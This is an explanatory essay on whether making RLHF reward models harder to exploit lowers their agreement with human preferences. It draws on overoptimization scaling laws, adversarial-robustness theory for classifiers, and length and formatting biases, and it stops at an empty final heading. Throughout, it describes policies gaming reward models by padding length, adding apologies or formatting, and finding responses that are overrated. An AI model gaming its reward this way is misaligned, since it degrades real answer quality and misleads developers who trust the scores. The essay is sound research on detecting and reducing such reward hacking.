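# Does making a reward model harder to exploit cost agreement with human preferences?

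## Reward models, preference accuracy and exploitation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, so that the responses people tend to choose receive higher scores, and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became popular partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method.

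A language model trained on a reward model's scores can learn to raise them without giving better answers. Developers therefore try to harden reward models, which means changing them or their training to make this exploitation more difficult. Hardening may make a reward model agree less often with human choices. Determining whether it does requires knowing how the scores are produced, how optimization affects them, and which kind of agreement is meant.

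### From choices to scores

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not how much better the chosen one was.

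To get scores out of such records, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Under this model the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training then minimizes the average, over all recorded pairs, of the loss

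−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the two scores are equal, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, its probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores. The network is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. It returns a number for any text, including kinds of text that never appeared in a labelled pair and whose scores the loss did little to constrain.

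### Optimizing the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from a language model, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model's weights, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. In both cases the language model is called the policy. The usual objective in reinforcement learning is to maximize

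average score − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

The reference is normally the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on. Best-of-n needs no penalty because n already limits the distance. The standard formula for that distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

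### Why an accurate model can be easy to exploit

Preference accuracy is the share of ordinary, unmodified response pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred response higher. Exploitability is how much optimization can raise the score without improving true quality. A reward model can have high preference accuracy and still be very exploitable.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses whose true quality is known. Reward model A ranks 999 of them perfectly but gives the worst response the highest score. The responses form 499,500 pairs, and model A gets only the 999 pairs containing the worst response wrong, so its preference accuracy is 99.8%. Yet best-of-n over all 1,000 responses always returns the worst one. If n different responses are drawn at random instead, the chance of returning the worst one is n/1,000, which is 0.2% for n = 2 and 10% for n = 100. An accuracy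 test is in effect best-of-2 averaged over many pairs, so the flaw lowers measured accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Reward model B sorts the same responses correctly into twenty groups of fifty by quality but reverses the order inside each group. It gets 24,500 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 95.1%. Best-of-1,000 returns the fiftieth-best response, which is still in the top 5%. A developer who replaced A with B would have made the reward model much harder to exploit but lost 4.7 points of accuracy. A developer who instead corrected the one bad score in A would have done better still and gained 0.2 points. Whether hardening a reward model lowers its accuracy therefore depends on which errors the hardening removes and what else it changes.

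Accuracy is an average over pairs that counts every wrong ranking equally, whereas optimization favors the responses whose scores are most inflated. Some wrong rankings do not harm training and a few help it, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), but others make the reward model easy to exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An apology is an example of a cue, a feature that correlates with human choices in the data but that a policy can add without improving the response.

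### How Gao and colleagues measured the effect

Observing quality fall while the score rises requires measuring true quality at many points during optimization, and human labels at that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI instead used the score of a large reward model, the "gold" reward, to stand in for true quality. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against each proxy and recorded both scores along the way. The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite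 network to capture, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes.

The gold reward first rose and then fell. The stage at which the proxy's score still climbs while the gold reward drops is called overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

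Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. Roughly, α measures how fast optimization raises the gold reward at first, and β measures how fast that benefit declines. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, so its good fit over the extended range was a real prediction. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at d = 0, and it probably fails near that point.

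One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a muddled definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than "A sponge". Results from single prompts are noisy, and the gold reward is also a stand-in for human preferences.

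Larger proxies did better, with β shrinking smoothly as the reward model grew. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons, but with fewer than that the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference, while training on the same comparisons four times made none. A bigger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It did not raise the gold reward achieved at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

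They also tested whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If so, ordinary improvements to a reward model increase both its agreement with human preferences and its robustness, and a conflict between the two would have to come from something that hardening does beyond ordinary training.

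Could a developer just collect more comparisons, then? Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the size of the dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This is very slow. If the fit holds beyond their data, a second gain as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion of them. (For the smallest proxy a plain log M curve fits almost as well, and would put the figure at 150 million.)

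Their theoretical model suggests why. It treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and bounds the gain over the initial policy by

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about the rest the data contain no information. The expected best of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). A KL budget well beyond log(pM) therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

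These results measure the gap between a proxy reward model and its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design does not measure the gap between the labels and what people actually want. Later sections return to this second gap, discussing annotators who themselves reward the cues that policies exploit. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their policies could not do.

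### Three things called accuracy

A reward model's accuracy depends on the response pairs used to measure it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a distribution over response pairs. Published claims about whether making a reward model harder to exploit lowers its accuracy rely on at least three such distributions.

Held-out accuracy is agreement on pairs from the same source as the training data, kept back for testing. It follows the training loss most closely, and it reflects any noise and bias in the labels. The noise can be large. When Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% differed from the gold ranking, so even the gold model would match only about 66% of such labels.

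Benchmark accuracy is the score on a public test set, and its meaning varies between benchmarks, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the name of the test set. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give each reward model four responses to a prompt. In most categories only one is correct, so guessing scores 25% instead of the usual 50%. "Correct" mostly means confirmed by a program, a vote among model answers, a rubric or a pair of judge models. The researchers deliberately avoided human preferences, which they considered too subjective a target. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

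A reward model can also score well on a benchmark and still make gross errors. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8 overall on RewardBench 2 and 93.2 in the category that tests whether it can tell on-topic answers from off-topic ones. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to search for responses that this reward model overrates. An attempt succeeded when the reward model and the judge ranked a pair of responses in opposite orders. With human annotators as judges, the success rate was 100% on a sample of about 50 pairs, and the reward model gave high scores to some responses that merely repeated the prompt. The success rates against two NVIDIA reward models were 83% and 79%. These models overrated responses with gibberish in the middle of a long text or missing punctuation.

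On-policy accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with the gold reward, or with people, on pairs of responses drawn from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues plot it in a toy problem where each "response" is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The network ranks points well in the region where the initial policy puts them. As the policy moves away from that region, accuracy on its new points drops quickly, and the true reward improves for a while and then gets worse. More data from the initial policy would not fix this, because a network too simple to fit the whole surface will fit it best where the data lie, and that fit is generally not the best one for the region the policy has moved to.

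*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference in prediction quality between the training pairs and the optimized policy's outputs the reward-model generalization gap. Because of this gap, a reward model with low error on its data distribution can still produce a policy that falls far short of the best one. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error rules it out, but test errors are seldom that low in practice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy.

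The quality of a reward on the policy's own outputs does not always collapse during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), where an answer key allowed a check of all 25,600 samples in each training run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so the same check needs fresh judgments as the policy changes. A reward model can also rank a policy's outputs accurately and still be exploitable. For example, if every output opens with a needless apology, the reward model may rank the outputs correctly against each other but score them all too high.

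Making a reward model harder to exploit could lower its agreement with human preferences on held-out pairs from the training source, leave its score on a public benchmark unchanged, and raise its agreement on the optimized policy's outputs. A report that gives only one of these figures could therefore make hardening seem to reduce agreement or to have no such effect. The question needs to specify which of the three measures falls when hardening lowers exploitability, and by how many points.

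## What robustness theory for classifiers predicts

Researchers earlier asked the same question about image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier choose the wrong class, and classifiers trained to withstand such changes are usually less accurate on unaltered images. Theorists disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is inevitable, largely because they make different assumptions about the data. The prediction for a reward model therefore depends on which assumptions hold for pairs of responses.

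Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right, and it corresponds to preference accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change an attacker is allowed to make. In most experiments, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, often 8/255 of the full range. Nobody can try every allowed change, so experimenters run an attack, an algorithm that searches for changes that cause errors. A weak attack misses some of these changes, so it overestimates robust accuracy.

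The usual defense is adversarial training. It searches for the most damaging allowed change to each training image x with label y, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss L on the changed image x′:

minimize over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x′), y), with x′ within ε of x.

### When accuracy depends on fragile features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which a classifier must lose accuracy to become robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

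With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can move the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, after which its sign is almost always wrong. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

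No classifier can escape the conflict. If standard accuracy on this distribution is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most

δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%. To see why, consider the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, and hence on at most a fifth of that 5%. The attack makes an input whose strong feature is right look exactly like an unmodified input from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier assigns at least four fifths of such inputs to the opposite class, so it keeps the correct label for at most a fifth of the attacked ones, and 20% of 95% is 19%. (Errors on other inputs would use up part of the 1% and lower the limit.)

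At 96% standard accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. At 95%, the limit rises to 95%, which the classifier that uses only the strong feature attains. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. Still, giving up only 4.9 points of standard accuracy, exactly what the fragile features had added, raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to 95%. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms: optimizing for accuracy on a fixed distribution favors every correlation that helps prediction, including those that break when conditions change.

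### Robust error as a sum

A classifier can fail under attack because it was already wrong, or because it was right but an allowed change tips it over. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call the share of inputs that are wrong from the outset the natural error, and the share that an attacker can tip over the boundary error. Then

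robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The same breakdown applies to a reward model. If it ranks 750 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and an attacker who may edit the rejected response can reverse 200 of those, the natural error is 25%, the boundary error is 20% and the robust error is 45%. The margin m is r(chosen) − r(rejected), and g is the largest increase in score that an allowed edit can give the rejected response. If a tie counts as an error, the 200 reversible pairs are those with 0 < m ≤ g.

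If hardening lowered accuracy by 2 points and left 100 reversible pairs, the robust error would fall to 27% + 10% = 37%. If it left 100 reversible pairs without lowering accuracy, the robust error would fall to 35%. Both outcomes are consistent with the equation, which is an identity that holds for every model and gives no reason to expect one term to rise when the other falls.

Zhang and colleagues show that accuracy and robustness can conflict by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 100%, because every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each. But this example is weak evidence that robustness reduces accuracy in practice. When an attacker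 moves a point into the next stripe, the point's true label changes, and robust error counts the accurate classifier's new answer as a mistake even though it is correct.

Their training method, TRADES, turns the sum into a loss. It minimizes the average of

φ(f(x)y) + max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ),

where the sign of f(x) gives the class, φ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows, and x′ ranges over the allowed changes to x. The term with the label y improves accuracy. The term with x′ pushes the boundary away from the data and needs no label. The constant λ sets the hardening strength: in the stripe example, a very large λ leads to the accurate classifier and a λ near 0 to the constant one. A reward model has a similar extreme. If it gives every response the same score, no edit can raise that score, but it ranks nothing.

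### When a classifier can be both accurate and robust

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves a more hopeful result. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and also withstands every change of size up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change of size up to r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from the others, so no other class becomes nearer.

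The researchers checked whether real images meet this condition. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual ε is 0.031. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, met the condition only after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. They concluded that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification, and that the distribution Tsipras and colleagues built is unrealistic because its classes overlap.

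This conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The classes in that distribution overlap, but a finite sample from it would easily pass the same test. With the values used above, two inputs with opposite labels typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. Even the closest such pair among tens of thousands of inputs would differ by about 4 in at least one feature, while the attack moves each feature by only 0.06. A gap between classes in a dataset therefore does not show that the distribution has one, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution.

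Their training experiments are more informative. On CIFAR-10, one TRADES network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly and withstood the attack on about 94% of them. On test images, those figures fell to 85.6% and 46.6%, compared with 93.8% and 0% for ordinary training. The TRADES network was clearly large enough to be accurate and robust on images it had seen, but this performance did not fully carry over to new ones.

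Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the same method's standard accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Its standard accuracy was 4.0 points below that of ordinary training when neither used dropout, and 2.6 points below when both did. On CIFAR-10, a gap of 7.4 points remained. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the larger of two networks lost no standard accuracy. TRADES gave it 99.6% standard and 98.7% robust accuracy, against 99.5% and 86.0% for ordinary training. The smaller network lost 1.7 points at the same hardening strength, so hardening can also lower standard accuracy when a network has too little capacity.

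### How limited data creates a cost

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show how extra, correctly labeled examples can make a linear regression model less accurate, even when the true function has no error on ordinary or perturbed inputs.

Suppose the true weights on three features are 1, 0 and some number w, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Many weights fit this point, and the estimator picks the smallest, (0, 0, w). Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, w). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong. If the second feature has a variance of 10 in the test data and the first a variance of 1, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. Adding another correct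 example, such as (1, −1, 0) with target 1, would determine both weights and bring the error to 0. Training a reward model on a few kinds of adversarial example could similarly make its scores for ordinary responses less accurate, and broader data could correct this.

Robust learning may need more examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved, for a simple data model, that it can need far more than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, calls this difference the sample complexity gap and reports that how many samples robust learning needs depends on the data distribution. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also says the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the role of the amount of training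 data.

Some of the missing data can be unlabeled. In robust self-training, a developer first trains an ordinary model on the labeled data and uses it to label a large set of new inputs. The developer then trains a second model robustly on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression this removes the cost entirely: the second model's standard error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes noise-free targets, unlimited unlabeled data and changes that leave the true target alone. On CIFAR-10, with half a million unlabeled images, part of the cost remained:

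| Training method | Unlabeled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

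Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points without the unlabeled images and by 4.6 points with them, compared with ordinary training on the same images. For TRADES, the drop shrank from 11.2 to 6.7 points. Adding the unlabeled images also raised robust accuracy for both methods, so the drops did not shrink because the models were less robust.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the kind of change the attacker can make. When the attacker could only rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them slightly, adversarial training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Many ordinary photographs are slightly rotated or off-center, which may be why learning to ignore these changes also helped on unmodified images.

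More labeled data can either increase or reduce the drop in standard accuracy from adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labeled set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only when data were plentiful. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, suggests how both can be true. When the allowed changes are small, the drop first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. When the changes are large enough to alter the true target, the drop persists even with unlimited data.

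### Whether scale has closed the gap

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran the largest test of scale so far in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 and similar synthetic images, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to choose the size and data for a final set of models. The best one, trained on 500 million samples, reached 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks. By comparison, *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists recent methods that give a small 18-layer network 81% to 82% standard accuracy and about 50% robust accuracy on the same dataset. Scale has therefore raised both figures together, but the best ordinary classifiers get almost 100% of CIFAR-10 right, so the robust model's standard accuracy is still about 6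 points lower.

The gap is wider on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, reports standard accuracy of 50% to 84% for robust ImageNet models, compared with 93.6% for its reference model. The gap is still substantial when the robust and ordinary models share an architecture. However, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional training data, so more data might still close the gap.

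Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computation developers use. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images that fooled the best network after the attack altered them. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels, because some had become unrecognizable and others now clearly showed a different class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The raters were few and not independent, but the result suggests that about 7% of the test set counted as errors only because the attack had made the original labels wrong.

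### From images to pairs of responses

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, extend the idea of an adversarial example to reward models. An attacker edits a rejected response, and the attack succeeds if the edited version scores higher than the chosen response. This definition lets us state the classifier results for rankings, but whether they remain true depends on their assumptions.

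Tsipras and colleagues' argument transfers most directly, since it needs only features that predict the labels and that an attacker can reverse. Length and formatting are plausible examples in preference data. Suppose one reward model scores only substance and agrees with 70% of human choices, while a second also uses length and formatting and agrees with 75%. If these cues behave like the weak features in the paper's construction, the second model's robust accuracy is at most 0.25 × 0.70/0.30, or 58%, while the first model's stays at 70%. Removing the cues then lowers held-out accuracy by 5 points, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not recover the loss.

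The theorem of Yang and colleagues does not apply to raw human choices. Two people can choose differently between the same two responses, so the same pair can carry both labels and the distance between the classes is zero. It is easy to discard a few noisy images, but annotators disagree too often to discard every disputed pair. The theorem therefore cannot rule out that hardening a reward model reduces its agreement with human preferences. The noise does not by itself cause such a reduction, because it limits the measured accuracy of ordinary and hardened reward models alike.

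A developer could instead define the correct label as the choice most people would make. Each pair then has one label, but pairs of nearly equal quality still lie close to the boundary, where a small edit can change which response is better. Errors on such pairs reduce measured accuracy only slightly. Suppose hardening reverses the ranking of 5% of all pairs, and in each of them 55% of people prefer the better response. Expected agreement with individual choices then falls by 0.5 points. If 88% prefer it, agreement falls by 3.8 points. A small loss of accuracy can therefore come from many reversed near-ties or a few serious mistakes.

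A more fundamental difference is that a policy writes new responses instead of making small edits to existing ones. Robustness within a small distance of the test responses doesn't protect against a bad response that resembles none of them. Letting the attacker replace the rejected response with any response worse than the chosen one would cover such cases, but it makes robust error too crude to be useful. Robust error counts reversals and doesn't measure how much quality each one loses. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, Model A overrated only the worst response, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can use that response to reverse every correctly ranked pair. Model B misordered responses only within groups of fifty and was much harder to exploit, but its robust error is still 98%.

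In other respects, a policy is a weaker attacker than the theorems assume. Tamber and colleagues describe it as an adaptive adversary, but it has to find high-scoring responses by sampling, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference. Even if no accurate model can withstand every possible attack, one might still withstand a particular policy with a limited KL budget. Ruling that out would require a bound on the quality lost at a given KL divergence, which none of these classifier theorems provides.

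Edits to text can also change which response people ought to prefer. In the PRISM example, replacing "Cyril Ramaphosa" with "Jacob Zuma" changes two words and makes a correct answer wrong. A reward model trained to ignore that edit would have to score a right and a wrong answer alike, much like the constant classifier in the stripe example. Any accuracy lost this way comes from a poor choice of allowed edits, not from a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The problem is less common with images because tiny pixel changes rarely alter what a picture shows, though Bartoldson and colleagues found exceptions. Text has no comparable measure of distance that separates harmless edits from those that change which response is better.

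Finally, a ranking depends only on relative scores. Yang and colleagues relate robustness to how fast a classifier's output changes as its input changes. For a reward model, this rate is meaningless without a scale. Dividing every score by 10 makes the output change ten times more slowly, but it also divides the margin m and the possible gain g by 10, so the same pairs remain reversible. Best-of-n would select the same responses. In reinforcement learning with an unchanged β, the division would have the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by 10, which holds the policy closer to its starting point. Hardening that only shrinks the scores could therefore appear to reduce exploitability without changing the reward model's ranking.

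With relative scoring, the effect of an attack also depends on which responses it changes. If adding an apology raises any response's score by 3 points, an attacker who adds one only to the rejected response reverses every correct pair with a margin of 3 or less. A policy that apologizes in every response, as in the earlier example, gains the same 3 points but reverses no pairs.

### Telling an unavoidable cost from an avoidable one

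Imagine the best possible reward model on a given test set, and the best possible one that also meets a given requirement for robustness. The difference between their accuracies is the unavoidable cost. Real models fall short of these ceilings, and a hardened model may fall further short of its own:

measured cost = unavoidable cost + (hardened model's shortfall − ordinary model's shortfall).

Suppose the highest achievable agreement with human preferences is 76% without the robustness requirement and 74% with it, while the actual models reach 72% and 68%. Hardening then lowers measured agreement by 4 points. Two of those points are unavoidable because the ceiling itself is 2 points lower. The other two arise because the hardened model is 6 points below its ceiling and the ordinary model only 4 below, and better data or training could recover them. The ceilings depend on the test set, so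 the same hardening can unavoidably lower agreement on labels that favor a cue but not on labels that don't.

Nobody knows the ceilings on agreement with human preferences, but a developer can estimate the gap between them by training ordinary and hardened reward models on increasing amounts of data. If hardening lowers agreement by 4 points with 10,000 comparisons, 3 with 40,000, 2.5 with 160,000 and 2.25 with 640,000, the drop appears to be approaching 2 points. If it goes from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5, it appears to be approaching zero. The hardened models must be equally exploitable at every dataset size, because the drop can also shrink when hardening becomes less effective. The developer also needs several dataset sizes, since Min and colleagues showed that a temporary drop can grow before it shrinks. This test would be most practical in an experiment with a gold reward.

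Changing the training method on the same data gives a partial answer sooner. If a larger network, dropout or unlabeled pairs recover some of the lost agreement without making the model easier to exploit, that part of the loss was avoidable. Any loss that remains may still be avoidable by a method nobody has tried. Performance on the training pairs is a less reliable guide. A hardened model that ranks them accurately and withstands attacks on them has enough capacity, but a large network could memorize its training pairs this way even if the underlying distribution made some loss of agreement inevitable.

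A developer can also ask careful raters to rejudge the pairs that the ordinary model ranked correctly and the hardened one did not, this time disregarding length and formatting. If the raters still prefer the response chosen originally, the hardened model has lost information about quality, which better data, better training or a better choice of allowed edits might restore. If they now see no difference or prefer the other response, the original choice probably depended on length or formatting. The hardened model could regain agreement on those pairs only by rewarding those cues again.

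## When human choices reward the cues that policies exploit

If annotators favor long or well-formatted answers, a reward model that ignores length and formatting will disagree with them more often. It loses accuracy on their labels because those cues help predict the labels, as the weak features do in the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The size of the loss depends on how strongly the labels favor the cues, and ignoring the cues can improve accuracy when different people supply the test labels.

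### How well length predicts choices

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues counted how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets. The share was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes on a technical forum determine the labels. It was 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model was prompted to write a better and a worse answer. Of these three, only WebGPT uses direct human comparisons. In the OpenAssistant test set used in *ODIN* (2024), people chose the longer response in 66% of pairs.

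Response length can help predict human choices even when chosen and rejected responses have similar average lengths. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Yet Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, raised a reward model's accuracy on this dataset from 72% to 75% by adding response length as an input. Their model can combine length with the text, so the useful signal may be whether an answer is long enough for its question. A toxicity score helped more, raising accuracy to 78%.

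Public leaderboards offer evidence from far more people. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that model rankings changed after controlling for length and Markdown formatting (such as headers, lists and bold text). Length had the largest effect, and Markdown's effects were secondary. A 2025 follow-up, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the regression and reported coefficients of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit increase on the regression's scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56% for length and to less than 51% for headers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a newer human-vote leaderboard that also adjusts for length and Markdown.

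These coefficients probably overstate the bias. The regression accounts for each model's overall strength but not for the quality of each answer, so if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the regression attributes some of the effect of quality to length. *Style Over Substance* (2025) offers more direct evidence of bias, since its evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Having judges rate accuracy separately from other qualities improved the judgments of language models but made no significant difference to those of crowd workers.

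### How a slight bias becomes exploitable

Choosing the longer response matches human preferences 56% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that reward models amplify such imbalances into a strong correlation between length and score. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning against that reward model increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in score came from answers scoring higher at the same length.

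They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length. The resulting policy beat the initial one in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward model. The judges were language models, which may also favor long answers.

Even fewer labels can make formatting exploitable. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports training a reward model on 71,600 ordinary pairs and a small number of artificial ones. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the two responses had identical text and the label favored the one in bold. In another 1.4%, a false label favored a response formatted as a list. The model then scored bold versions higher 89.0% of the time and list versions 92.5% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* also reports a significant bias when less than 1% of the data is biased.

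In this case, ignoring the cue should barely reduce agreement with human preferences. A reward model that gave bold and plain versions the same score would miss at most the 0.7% of labels that depend on bold type, and a policy could no longer gain anything by adding it. But the method of removing the bias matters, because filtering the training data reduced it only partially and caused a substantial drop on RewardBench.

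### What removing length did to accuracy

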